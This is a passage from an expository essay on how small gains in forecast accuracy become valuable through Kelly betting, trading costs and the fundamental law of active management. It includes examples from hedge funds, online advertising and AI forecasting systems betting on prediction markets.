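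Direct evidence is scarce. The same review describes MI-GENES, a trial in which researchers told some of the 203 participants their genetic risk of heart disease. Six months later, 39% of the informed group had started statins, compared with 22% of the others, and the informed group's LDL cholesterol averaged 96.5 mg/dL, compared with 105.9 mg/dL. The informed group also seemed to have fewer serious cardiovascular events over the next nine and a half years, but there were too few events to be confident. The trial shows that a genetic result can persuade people to take statins, but not that the extra accuracy was responsible, since another kind of warning might have worked as well. A meta-analysis found that genetic results had no significant effect on smoking, diet or exercise. *Polygenic risk scores for cardiovascular disease* (2026) concludes that the scores' usefulness in routine care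 is not yet established.

If 7% of people at intermediate risk have an event within ten years and testing prevents one event per 336 people, a conventional trial of testing would need more than 200,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Researchers would need far fewer if they tested everyone first and randomised only the people whom the score moved above the threshold. About 11% of that group would have an event without statins, so if statins prevent a fifth of events, around 5,500 participants would be enough. To find them, researchers would have to test about 42,000 people at intermediate risk.

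## Valuing a gain when stakes are reinvested

In medicine, the benefits of a small improvement in accuracy add up, because each event prevented is worth about as much as the last. But they compound for an investor who puts her winnings into the next bet.

The mathematics comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* by Kelly (1956), a researcher at Bell Labs. Kelly imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire, with some errors, while he can still bet on them. If the wire is right more often than not, the gambler maximises his average winnings by betting everything on every game, but he will almost certainly go broke eventually. Kelly worked out what fraction of his money he should bet instead.

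### The Kelly stake

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. It costs q dollars, and the true chance of the event is p, which is higher than q. A bettor who knows p has an edge of p − q. In general, an edge is the difference between a forecaster's probability and the one implied by the price, when the forecaster's is closer to the truth.

If she spends a fraction f of her wealth on contracts, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f(1 − q)/q and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Her wealth after many bets is the product of these factors, so its logarithm is a sum, which over a long series grows at a steady average rate:

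growth per bet = p × ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the Kelly stake, the fraction of wealth to bet that gives the fastest long-run growth:

f = (p − q)/(1 − q)

A bettor who knows that a 50-cent contract has a 51% chance of paying should therefore stake 2% of her wealth. The mathematician Edward Thorp, who used Kelly's method at blackjack, gave a simple version for even-money bets, in which the bettor stakes a fraction of her capital equal to her expected profit per dollar bet.

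With this stake, a win multiplies her wealth by p/q and a loss multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Putting these factors into the growth formula gives

growth per bet = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The right-hand side is the relative entropy of p to q, which measures how far q is from the true chance p and is zero only when they are equal. For a small edge it is about (p − q)²/(2q(1 − q)), so doubling the edge roughly quadruples the growth rate.

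Relative entropy is also the average improvement in log score from forecasting p instead of q. The growth of a Kelly bettor's bankroll therefore depends on how far her log score beats the market's. When prices are near 50%, her growth per bet is about twice the improvement in her Brier score over the market's.

### What an edge is worth

The table shows 10,000 even-money bets, made one after another. "Typical" means the median.

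| Chance of winning | Kelly stake | Growth per bet | Typical final wealth | Average profit from betting $1 each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.0002 | 7 times the start | $200 |
| 52% | 4% | 0.0008 | 3,000 times | $400 |
| 53% | 6% | 0.0018 | 66 million times | $600 |

The last column is for someone who can't reinvest, like the gambler in Kelly's paper whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week. Each extra percentage point is worth another $200 to him. For the bettor who reinvests, the first point of edge adds 0.0002 to growth, the second 0.0006 and the third 0.0010. Each point adds more than the one before because a larger edge earns more on every dollar she bets and also justifies larger bets.

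A new piece of information is not necessarily worth more than the last. Suppose a bettor with a typical edge of 1 point learns something that typically moves her forecasts by 1 point, sometimes up and sometimes down. If she is calibrated throughout, the Brier gains add, so her growth rate only doubles, from 0.0002 to 0.0004. To raise her typical edge to 2 points, she would need information that typically moves her forecasts by 1.7 points. Still, doubling her growth rate multiplies her final wealth by about 7 again, to about 55 times what she started with.

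In the American football data, the betting market beat the simple win-loss model by about 0.009 in Brier score. If a bookmaker had set his prices using that model, a bettor with the market's forecasts could have grown her wealth by about 1.8% per game. That compounds to roughly a hundredfold over a season of 256 games, if she could have bet on them one at a time. No bookmaker would offer those prices, and a bettor profits only if her forecasts are more accurate than the prices she is actually offered.

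Barron and Cover (1988), in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*, extended Kelly's result from gambling to investment in general. They measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each bit can at most double an investor's wealth, compared with what she would have had without it, and may be worth nothing. In one of their examples, one stock always returns the investor's money and another loses either a quarter or half of it, with equal probability. Learning which loss is coming provides a full bit, but nobody would buy the second stock either way.

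These growth rates also assume that the bettor's own money doesn't move the price. *Entropy-Reducing Properties of Predictive Financial Models* (Macleod and Thomison, 1993) points out that Kelly's result holds only if informed bettors control a small share of the total capital. That condition may no longer hold once a bettor has multiplied her wealth by 3,000.

### A fortune is also evidence

An edge that has made someone rich will usually be visible in her record. If the price is right, the number of wins in n bets has a mean of nq and a standard deviation of √(nq(1 − q)). Let z be the number of standard deviations by which her wins exceed that mean. For a bettor with true chance p, it is typically (p − q)√n / √(q(1 − q)). Half the square of this is n(p − q)²/(2q(1 − q)), which is also her total growth over n bets. So

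log of final wealth ÷ starting wealth = z²/2

| z | Typical final wealth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times the start |
| 2 | 7 times |
| 3 | 90 times |
| 4 | 3,000 times |
| 5 | 270,000 times |

For even-money bets that each stake the same fraction of wealth, z²/2 is also about the most that the natural log of wealth could have grown over a given record, even with the fraction chosen in hindsight. A thousandfold gain therefore needs a z of at least 3.7. A bettor who reports such a gain from a record with a z of 2 must have varied the fraction they staked, and they may have been lucky in when they bet the most.

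For a bettor who uses Kelly stakes, the growth in her wealth measures exactly how strongly the results favor her probabilities over the market's. If she gives an outcome probability p and the market prices it at q, a win multiplies her wealth by p/q. If she has turned $1 into $1,000, the results were 1,000 times as likely under her probabilities as under the market's. Barron and Cover note that relative entropy also determines how quickly a statistical test can tell two probability distributions apart.

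At 51%, reaching a z of 2 takes 10,000 bets, but confirming a Brier gain of 0.0001 takes 40,000 questions. The bets only need to be enough to rule out a true chance of 50%. A forecast of 51% is more accurate than one of 50% only if the true chance is above 50.5%, and ruling out everything up to 50.5% takes four times as many cases because 50.5% is half as far from 51% as 50% is.

### Trading costs

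Bookmakers commonly offer odds of 10/11 on evenly matched contests, so a bettor risks $11 to win $10. This is the same as paying 52.4 cents for a contract that pays $1, so she must win 52.4% of her bets to break even.

| Chance of winning | Profit per dollar staked | Kelly stake | Growth per bet | Typical final wealth after 10,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | −0.7% | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| 53% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.00008 | 2.2 times the start |
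| 54% | 3.1% | 3.4% | 0.00053 | 190 times |

With costs, going from 53% to 54% accuracy multiplies the profit per dollar staked by 2.6 and the growth rate by about 7. Without costs, it would multiply the growth rate by only 1.8. But going from 50% to 52%, which would multiply wealth by 3,000 without costs, is worth nothing when costs are included.

Costs therefore bring back the threshold that made small gains worthless for many single decisions, and the pattern of revisions matters again. Suppose two forecasters each have a Brier gain of 0.0004 over a fair price of 50%. The first is always 2 points more accurate than the price. The second agrees with the price 99 times in 100 and is 20 points more accurate the other time. Without costs, both can grow their wealth by about 0.0008 per contest. At odds of 10/11, the first can't bet profitably, while the second keeps about three quarters of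 her growth.

AI systems have had the same problem. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had leading language models of early 2026 bet throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models had detailed match data and faced a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%. Every model lost money on average over its five runs. The best, GPT-5.4, lost an average of 8%, and only 3 of 25 runs ended in profit.

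Even with the margin, a model with no edge could have finished almost level by betting pennies, because the rules required only one bet per matchday and allowed bets that small. One season is a small sample and newer models may do better, but the models in this test evidently bet too much on edges they didn't have.

### When the bettor's probabilities are wrong

So far the bettor has known the true chance, p. If she instead believes it is b and stakes accordingly, her growth per bet is the relative entropy of p to q (the market's divergence from the truth) minus the relative entropy of p to b (her own divergence). Stiffelman (2026), in *Investing is Compression*, concludes that a bettor has to disagree with the market and be closer to the truth than it is.

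The next table again covers 10,000 even-money bets without costs. The true chance of winning is always 52%.

| Bettor's belief | Stake | Growth per bet | Typical final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.0006 | 400 times the start |
| 52% | 4% | 0.0008 | 3,000 times |
| 53% | 6% | 0.0006 | 400 times |
| 54% | 8% | about 0 | roughly unchanged |
| 55% | 10% | −0.0010 | a loss of over 99.9% |

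The bettor who believes 55% is right about which side to back, and her average profit on each bet is 0.4% of her wealth. She is still almost certain to be ruined, because a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves her with 99% of what she had. The loss from such swings grows with the square of the stake, while her average profit grows only in proportion to it.

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) gives the growth from even-money bets with a small edge δ and a stake a as 2aδ − a²/2. Growth is highest at a = 2δ, the Kelly stake, and falls to zero at twice that stake. This curve also has a flat maximum. Betting either half or one and a half times the Kelly stake keeps three quarters of the maximum growth, but the larger stake makes swings in wealth three times as large as the smaller one does. A bettor who is unsure of her edge should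 therefore err towards small stakes.

An overconfident forecaster can profit from fixed bets but lose money when reinvesting. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 50 cents, and the event's true chance is 60%. One forecaster says 45% and another says 90%. The first is closer, but she bets against the event and loses 10 cents per contract on average, while the second gains 10 cents. If they reinvested and used Kelly stakes, both would lose in the long run, and the second would lose much faster because she would stake 80% of her wealth each time.

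*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) treats this as a defect of Kelly betting, because other methods can sometimes profit from a model that is less accurate than the bookmaker's. But the forecaster who says 90% could solve her problem by betting a quarter of her Kelly stake. She would then bet 20% of her wealth, which is the Kelly stake for a true chance of 60%.

A gain in Brier score doesn't guarantee growth either. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, describe an event with three outcomes where a forecaster beats the market on the Brier score but would lose money with Kelly stakes. She gives 4% to an outcome whose true chance is 80%, while the market gives it 10%. Growth under Kelly betting depends on the log score, which penalizes such a low probability for a likely outcome more heavily than the Brier score does.

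Gu and colleagues propose a different rule, in which a forecaster buys contracts in proportion to the gap between her forecast and the price. They prove that she profits on average if her expected Brier score is better than the market's and her trades don't move the price too much. They also tested their approach with real money for a month on the exchange Kalshi, where one of them works, and called the results encouraging. A month is a short time to tell an edge from luck, and a profit on average doesn't guarantee growth if she stakes too much when she reinvests.

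### Betting a fraction of the Kelly stake

Many professionals use fractional Kelly, betting a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake each time. This is equivalent to betting the full Kelly stake on a weighted average of your own forecast and the market price. Betting half the Kelly stake gives the two equal weight.

Betting half the Kelly stake can be right even for a calibrated forecaster. In the earlier football match, whose outcome depends on injuries and the weather, suppose a bettor who follows only the injuries puts the chance at 60%, the market price reflects only the weather and implies 40%, and the true chance is 50%. If she bets the full Kelly stake, her growth is zero, because she and the market are equally far from the truth. Half that stake is the full Kelly stake for a 50% chance, so it gives her the fastest possible growth.

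Grady and colleagues describe how Bill Benter applied the same logic to betting on Hong Kong horse races. He combined a computer model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, then staked only a fraction of the amount given by Kelly's formula.

Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, show that bettors should reduce their stakes when they have only an estimate of the chance of winning. Their reduced stakes did better than full Kelly stakes in simulations and on tennis betting data. For even-money bets, Aldous and Bruss's growth formula implies that the best fraction of the Kelly stake is δ²/(δ² + σ²), where δ is the true edge and σ is the typical error of estimates that scatter around it. With an edge of 2 points, the best stake is 80% of the Kelly stake if the typical error is 1 point, and 50% if it is 2 points.

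If the contracts that a bettor rates at 55% and can buy for 50 cents do pay off 55% of the time, the full Kelly stake is right however unsure she is about each one, because her average growth depends only on how often such bets win. The blog post *Never Go Full Kelly* therefore goes too far in saying that Baker and McHale showed the full stake to be too large whenever there is any uncertainty. The full stake does require her to be calibrated on the bets she actually makes. She bets where she disagrees most with the price, which is also where her own errors are likely to be largest.

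Aldous and Bruss calculate results for a bettor who makes no allowance for her errors and bets whenever her estimate is above the price. If her true edge and her typical error are both 1 point, she gets only about a quarter of the growth she would get if she knew the true chance. With the same errors and no edge, she would typically lose 63% of her wealth over 10,000 bets, even though the odds are fair.

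They report that they found it difficult to improve on this strategy by adjusting the stakes. In their model, however, halving every stake would raise the share of growth from 25% to about 60% when the edge and the error are equal, but reduce it from 89% to 72% when the edge is three times the error. The right adjustment depends on how the edge compares with the error, and a bettor may need thousands of bets to find that out.

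The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) bets a quarter of the Kelly stake because its probabilities are only estimates. If those estimates were exactly right, it would give up 56% of its possible growth. But at even money and without costs, its wealth would grow even if its true edge were only slightly more than an eighth of its estimate.

### Trading on tomorrow's front page

In *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024), the investment firm Elm Wealth tested how well people size their bets when they have unusually good information. It gave 118 young adults with training in finance $50 each to trade a US stock index and government bonds. Before choosing their trades, they saw the front page of the Wall Street Journal from a day in the future, with the market prices blacked out. They did this for 15 different days and could borrow heavily to increase their bets.

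The players gained 3.2% on average. About 45% lost money and 16% went bust. They predicted the direction of the market correctly in 51.5% of about 2,000 trades. That would not be statistically significant even if the trades were independent, which they weren't, because they all involved the same 15 days. The players were right more often about bonds than about stocks, but they bet more on stocks. On about 30% of the days they traded, their positions were more than 20 times their capital.

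Elm Wealth then invited five veteran traders to play unsupervised. They were right about 63% of the time, and all of them made money, with an average gain of 130% and a median of 60%. They passed up about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on others.

Accuracy probably explains more of the gap in profits than bet size does, although Elm Wealth attributes the difference mostly to bet size. Poor sizing does explain why so many of the younger players went bust. At even money, an edge of 13 points allows about 75 times as much growth as an edge of 1.5 points. Twenty even-money bets at 63%, with Kelly stakes, would typically double a bettor's money, which is close to what the veterans achieved. Elm Wealth estimates that sensible, constant leverage would have raised the younger players' average gain only to 10%. That estimate leaves out any gain from betting more on the best opportunities,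 as the veterans did, but identifying those opportunities is itself a form of forecasting accuracy.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson thought most people had no good reason to maximise the growth of their wealth. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), he accepted that someone who follows Kelly's rule will almost certainly end up richer, after enough bets, than someone who follows his own taste for risk. But terrible outcomes remain possible, and a cautious person may reasonably give up some growth to make them less likely.

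A simulation in Ziemba (2016), *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, shows what can go wrong. In each of 1,000 runs, a bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 cents per dollar staked.

| | Full Kelly stake | Half Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Runs ending above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |
| Runs that failed to make a profit | 130 | 46 |
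| Worst result | $18 | $145 |

Ziemba, who has long promoted Kelly investing, agrees that Samuelson's points are correct in theory. He replies that they are reasons to use the method carefully, often with smaller stakes, rather than to reject it.

Stiffelman goes further and argues that the information theorist Thomas Cover proved Samuelson wrong. Cover and Robert Bell studied a contest in which each of two investors tries to finish with more money than the other. The best strategy is a randomised version of Kelly's, even if the contest lasts only one round. This doesn't answer Samuelson, because wanting to beat a rival is also a preference, and someone saving for retirement may not share it.

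A long-run advantage can also take a very long time to appear, as *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* shows for risky investments. On even-money bets with a 51% chance of winning, a full-Kelly bettor would need about 160,000 bets to have a 98% chance of being ahead of a half-Kelly bettor. After 10,000 bets, she has only a 69% chance of being ahead and a 16% chance of having less money than she started with.

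Samuelson's objection changes how much a given edge is worth, but the value still increases with the square of the edge. A bettor who is twice as averse to risk as Kelly's rule implies, and whose attitude to risk stays the same as she gets richer, should bet half the Kelly stake when her edge is small. She would consider those bets equal in value to guaranteed growth at half the Kelly rate. She would therefore value 10,000 even-money bets with a 51% chance of winning as much as a guaranteed 2.7-fold increase in wealth, and the same number at 52% as much as a guaranteed 55-fold increase.

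## Spreading a small edge over many decisions

A bettor with a 51% chance of winning each even-money bet needs about 10,000 bets to multiply her money by seven. At one bet a day, that would take 27 years. An investment fund can hold thousands of positions at once, so a tiny edge on each can produce a fairly steady profit within a year.

Casinos rely on the same effect. Kahn (2018), in *The Future of Investment Management*, imagines gamblers who bet $2.5 million on even numbers at an American roulette wheel. The casino wins on 20 of the 38 numbers, so it keeps about 5% of the money on average. If the gamblers put everything on one spin, the casino has a 47% chance of losing $2.5 million. If they make 100,000 bets of $25, the casino will usually keep between 4.5% and 5.9% of the money. Splitting the money into small bets removes almost all of the casino's risk without changing its average profit.

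### The fundamental law

In 1989 Richard Grinold published a formula for this effect, known as the fundamental law of active management. It uses the information coefficient, which is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes across many decisions, and breadth, which is the number of effectively independent decisions to which an investor applies her skill in a period, usually a year.

Suppose an investor makes N independent bets in a year, with each forecast and outcome measured in standard deviations from its average so that the bets are comparable. Let IC be the information coefficient.

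- If the forecast for a bet is z, the expected outcome is IC × z. With an IC of 0.02, a stock whose forecast is one standard deviation above average should do 0.02 standard deviations better than average.
- The investor stakes an amount proportional to z, and bets against the stock when z is negative. Her expected profit on the bet is IC × z², which averages IC because z² averages 1.
- Her total profit therefore averages N × IC. The variances of independent bets add up, so the standard deviation of the total is about √N.

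Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives

information ratio = IC × √N

The information ratio is the average return above a benchmark, such as a stock index, per unit of risk. An information coefficient of 0.02 over 2,500 independent bets gives a ratio of 0.02 × √2,500, or 1.0. A coefficient of 0.03 gives 1.5. Kahn puts a manager with a ratio of 0.5 in the top quarter of the profession and one with 1.0 in the top tenth, before expenses. If returns follow a bell curve, a manager with a ratio of 1.0 beats the benchmark in 84% of years, and one with 1.5 in 93%.

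These coefficients correspond to very small accuracy gains. For calibrated forecasts of events that happen half the time, the information coefficient is twice the typical distance of the forecasts from 50%. With a coefficient of 0.02, forecasts are typically 1 percentage point from 50%, and their Brier score is 0.0001 better than that of always forecasting 50%. Kahn calls a coefficient of 0.05 good and 0.10 great, which correspond to typical distances of 2.5 and 5 points.

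If a Kelly bettor's wins exceed chance by some number of standard deviations, the logarithm of her wealth grows by half the square of that number. The information ratio is the typical value of that number for a year, so the log wealth of an investor who uses Kelly stakes can grow by half the squared ratio each year. With a ratio of 1.0, that growth is 0.5, or a gain of 65%, and with a ratio of 1.5 she can triple her money in a year. Few investors would take the full Kelly stake, because with a ratio of 1.0 the standard deviation of their annual returns would be 100%.

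To reach a ratio of 1.5 without improving her forecasts, an investor with a coefficient of 0.02 would need 5,625 independent bets instead of 2,500. Finding them may be difficult, because breadth is the number of independent bets, not the number of stocks she owns or trades she makes. In one of Kahn's examples, an investor follows 300 stocks and gets new information about 12 of them each week, so her breadth is 12 × 52, or 624. Trading all 300 stocks every day would not increase it, because most of those trades would be based on old forecasts.

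### How correlation destroys breadth

The law assumes that the bets win and lose independently. If the profits on every pair of bets have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is N + N(N − 1)ρ instead of N. The average profit doesn't change, so the information ratio is the same as for a smaller number of independent bets:

effective breadth = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This is also the formula for correlated forecasting questions. The table uses an information coefficient of 0.02.

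| Correlation between bets | Effective breadth of 2,500 bets | Information ratio | Kelly growth per year | Ratio with 25,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 1.0 | 65% | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | 714 | 0.53 | 15% | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 96 | 0.20 | 1.9% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.2% | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.01 between bets, which few people would notice in a chart, removes 96% of the breadth. Effective breadth cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so even a million such bets would count as fewer than 100 independent ones.

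Breadth depends on the correlation between the profits, which may differ greatly from the correlation between the stocks. Most stocks fall together in a crash, but an investor who owns half of them and has bet against the other half loses little from the shared fall. *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management* (Menchero, 2017) gives an exact formula for breadth that accounts for all the correlations between assets. In its simplest example, an investor chooses among 2,500 stocks using a signal that also exposes her to one shared source of risk. If that shared risk is only 5% as large as the risk specific to each stock, the square root of her breadth falls from 50 to below 20, and her information ratio falls by the same proportion.

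Menchero also calculated the breadth of 11 common investment styles using a risk model for American stocks from April 2015. Among the roughly 3,000 companies in the Russell 3000 index, choosing stocks by their growth gave an effective breadth of about 1,700, but choosing them by company size gave only 90. In the S&P 500, which has about 500 stocks, the growth style had a breadth of over 700. Breadth can exceed the number of stocks because some positions hedge each other, so Menchero avoids describing it as a number of independent bets.

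### Skill that comes and goes

A forecasting method may work well one year and badly the next. All the bets that depend on it do well or badly together, which has the same effect as a correlation between them. Menchero describes a version of the law by Ding and Martin in which the information ratio can't exceed the average information coefficient divided by its standard deviation over time. If the coefficient averages 0.02 and has a standard deviation of 0.02, the ratio is 0.71 with 2,500 bets and 0.95 with 25,000, and it stays below 1.0 however many bets are added.

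Qian and Hua (2004), in *Active Risk and Information Ratio*, measured this effect for 60 strategies that chose American stocks between 1987 and 2003. They set each portfolio's risk at 5% a year according to a standard risk model, but the actual risk averaged 7.7% and reached 13.1%. One strategy, which favoured companies with high gross profits relative to their price, beat its benchmark by 6.2% a year. Its information ratio was 0.90 because its actual risk was 6.9%. At the intended risk, the ratio would have been 1.24.

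An investor can at least learn how much her skill varies. When Qian and Hua used the first half of the data to correct the risk estimates, the average risk in the second half was 4.7%, close to the target. The correction helps her choose how much to invest, but it doesn't restore the lost ratio, because a smaller position reduces profit as well as risk.

### From forecasts to trades

Many funds also can't act fully on their forecasts. If a company makes up 0.1% of the benchmark and the fund may not bet against stocks, the most the manager can do in response to a terrible forecast for the company is to hold none of its stock, which is only 0.1 percentage points below its benchmark weight. In 2002 Roger Clarke, Harindra de Silva and Steven Thorley added a third term to the law, the transfer coefficient, to account for such restrictions. It is the correlation between the ideal portfolio's returns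 and the actual portfolio's, and it multiplies the information ratio. *The Fundamental Law of Active Portfolio Management* (Clarke, de Silva and Thorley, 2006) extended the coefficient to assets with correlated returns.

Under common restrictions, the transfer coefficient is between about 0.3 and 0.8. A coefficient of 0.5 halves an information ratio of 1.0 and cuts the possible growth from 65% a year to 13%. For such a fund, permission to bet against stocks may be worth more than a better forecasting model.

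Trading costs reduce the ratio further, as *Turnover-Adjusted Information Ratio* (2021) shows for several ways of building a portfolio. Kahn gives the expected excess return on a stock as its volatility times the information coefficient times the forecast in standard deviations. For a stock that typically moves 6% a month relative to the market, a forecast of one standard deviation and a coefficient of 0.02 give an expected profit of 0.12%. If trading costs 0.10%, only 0.02% remains. With a coefficient of 0.03, the expected profit after costs is 0.08%, four times as much. If the expected profit before costs is smaller than the cost of the trade, making more such trades increases the expected loss.

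### The Michauds' objection

The law's best-known critics are Richard and Robert Michaud. *Equity Optimization Issues IV* (Michaud and Michaud, 2005) accepts the mathematics but argues that the law has misled fund managers into trading too many stocks too often. Unlike a casino, which knows its exact edge on every spin, an investor has to estimate hers and may be wrong about whether she has one. The Michauds' investment firm, New Frontier Advisors, holds the licence for a patented method of building portfolios that allows for such errors, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

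The Michauds argue that skill falls as breadth rises, because an analyst who has to cover twice as many stocks will know less about each. They also argue that most funds rank stocks using a handful of measures, such as earnings relative to price, and that if one of these measures stops working, it fails for every stock at once. They therefore think the breadth of most funds' methods is unlikely to be much above five, however many stocks the funds hold.

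That figure is far too low for some strategies. The extra risk that Qian and Hua found implies that their average strategy had an effective breadth of over a thousand, or about 42% of the number of stocks. But those portfolios could bet against any stock and hedged against 69 shared sources of risk. An ordinary fund that does neither may have an effective breadth much closer to the Michauds' estimate.

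Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2019) later tested the law by simulation in *Estimation Error and the "Fundamental Law of Active Management"*. They treated the past returns of 500 American stocks as the truth and gave simulated investors only noisy estimates of each stock's expected return. They repeated the test thousands of times with random selections of 5 to 500 stocks. Portfolios with no restrictions performed far worse than the law predicts and improved only slowly as the number of stocks grew. Banning bets against stocks improved the results by limiting the damage from bad estimates. With few stocks, holding equal amounts of each also worked much better than the unrestricted method, for much the same reason that equal weights can beat regression in small samples.

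*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) reached a more favourable conclusion. It found that investors with modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimising their portfolios, even after trading costs, and do better as they consider more assets. On real data, optimised portfolios had a better ratio of return to risk than equally weighted ones in 20 of 21 problems with many assets. The Michauds and Esch objected in a *Comment* (2019) that the study left out most of the estimation error, but Allen and colleagues denied this.

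The two sides disagree mainly about whether investors remain as skillful when breadth grows. Suppose an investor has a coefficient of 0.02 on 2,500 stocks and adds 2,500 more on which her coefficient is 0.005. If she treats all her forecasts as equally good, her information ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.88. If she knows which forecasts are weaker and stakes less on them, it rises to 1.03. Additional bets do harm when the investor overestimates her skill on them, and they may add very little even when she doesn't.

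Computers make it easier to maintain skill across many stocks, as ThinkAdvisor's *A Fundamental Debate* (2006) argued in reply to the Michauds. Their example of the overworked analyst doesn't apply to a program that can read every company's accounts. This reply doesn't answer their point about shared measures, since the program may make the same mistake about every company. The CFA Institute's *Analysis of Active Portfolio Management* (2026) still teaches the law to investment professionals, but lists uncertainty about the information coefficient and the definition of breadth among the law's limitations.

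### Right 50.75% of the time

Robert Mercer of the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies told a friend, "We're right 50.75 percent of the time", according to Rosser's notes on *The Man Who Solved the Market*, Gregory Zuckerman's book about the firm. The Economist's *A life’s rich tapestry* puts the average return of Renaissance's main fund, Medallion, at 66% a year before fees.

The law gives the breadth that such a small edge would need. If every bet is the same size and pays even money, being right 50.75% of the time means an information coefficient (IC) of 0.015. If the firm bets more when its forecasts are stronger, the IC can be higher, because its larger bets are right more often. When forecasts and outcomes follow bell curves, Kahn approximates the share of correct forecasts as ½ + IC/π, so being right 50.75% of the time means an IC of 0.024.

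| Information ratio | Independent bets per year, all the same size | Independent bets per year, sized by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4,400 | 1,800 |
| 2.0 | 17,800 | 7,200 |
| 3.3 | 48,000 | 20,000 |

The last row is for a fund that earns 66% a year with a standard deviation of 20%, a level of risk chosen only for illustration. It would need about 80 to 190 independent bets every trading day. That is possible for a firm that trades by computer. Keeping the bets independent is much harder. Since effective breadth can't exceed 1/ρ, the average correlation between the profits would have to be below 0.00005 for a breadth of 20,000. If Mercer's figure is right, Renaissance's achievement lay at least as much in finding bets that didn't fail together as in forecasting each one. (The firm could manage with fewer bets if its winning trades were larger than its losing ones, which a percentage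 of correct trades doesn't reveal.)

Medallion also ran into a limit on size. At 66% a year before fees, $1 million would grow to about $4 trillion in 30 years. The Economist puts the fund's total trading profits since 1988 at $100 billion, mostly for its own employees. The owners must therefore have taken out most of their profits, presumably because the fund couldn't invest much more money at the same return.

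### Advertisements and app stores

For an online advertiser, unlike an investor, the value of a better forecast is the gain per decision multiplied by the number of decisions, rather than by the square root of that number. Correlation between outcomes doesn't change the average profit from showing an advertisement, and a large company cares little about the risk on each one.

Suppose a website must choose between two advertisements, and its old model gives each a 2% chance of a click. A better model typically revises each estimate by 0.2 percentage points, independently of the other. This improves the Brier score by only 0.000004. But if the site shows whichever advertisement now has the higher estimate, the average chance of a click rises by about 0.11 percentage points, to 2.11%. That is nearly 6% more clicks, or 1.1 million more for every billion advertisements shown. The gain is smaller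 when one advertisement is already clearly better.

Google reported a similar result in 2016 for Wide & Deep, a model that recommended apps in its app store. On past data, the model's C-statistic was 0.728, compared with 0.726 for the model it replaced. In a live experiment, it increased the number of apps people acquired by 3.9%. Another model in the same experiment had a lower C-statistic than the original, at 0.722, and still increased acquisitions by 2.9%. So a tiny gain in accuracy can come with a commercially important gain in sales, but the score on past data predicted the size of that gain poorly. A company with millions of users can measure sales directly by giving each model to a random group of them.

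### $35 to $2 million

Prediction markets offer many small bets, but most can absorb little money. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the founder of Preseen, an AI forecasting company, said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, a 57,000-fold gain. A bettor with no edge, trading at fair prices, has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever multiplying their money that much. Kalshi has a great many users, and the lucky ones are the most likely to tell their story, but AI systems also do well in forecasting contests, which makes it more plausible that the gain came from skill.

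The edge didn't need to be large. Alexander writes that AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week. With 200 even-money bets a week for 30 weeks, settled one after another and without costs, an average edge of about 3 percentage points would have been enough.

Alexander asked the founder whether he could do it again over the next seven months, which would have brought him more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because his AI had already made the easy profits and people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest.

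Price impact eventually stops such growth. Suppose a contract is 3 cents too cheap, and every 10,000 contracts the bettor buys raise the average price she pays by 1 cent. She makes the most money by buying 15,000 contracts, which cost her about $7,500 if the price is near 50 cents. Buying that many halves her average edge to 1.5 cents per contract, so her expected profit is 15,000 × 1.5 cents, or $225. With 200 such markets a week, she can earn at most $45,000 a week on average. Her profits grow with her wealth only until she can afford the best stake in every market.

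Better accuracy still helps at that stage. If the contract were 6 cents too cheap, she would buy twice as many and make twice as much on each, for a $900 profit. With price impact, as with Kelly betting, the value of an edge increases with its square. But the profit no longer compounds, so a gain in accuracy that would multiply a small bettor's fortune adds only a fixed weekly amount to a large bettor's.

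The cost of each forecast also limits how many decisions a small edge can be spread over. Alexander paid $8 for one from FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company. That is a small expense when the bettor stands to make $225 from a market, but in a market a hundred times thinner she would make $2.25, less than the price of the forecast. The limit is much tighter in advertising. If a click is worth $1, the better model in the example adds about a tenth of a cent per advertisement shown, so it must cost less than that to run.

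Finally, many copies of one AI model provide less breadth than the same number of independent forecasters, because they share errors. If the model underestimates how often governments miss deadlines, bets on those deadlines will tend to lose, whichever copy places them. Averaging more copies' answers to the same question doesn't remove the shared error either. If each copy is typically 6 percentage points from the true chance and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, averaging an unlimited number of copies would reduce the typical error only to 4.2 points.

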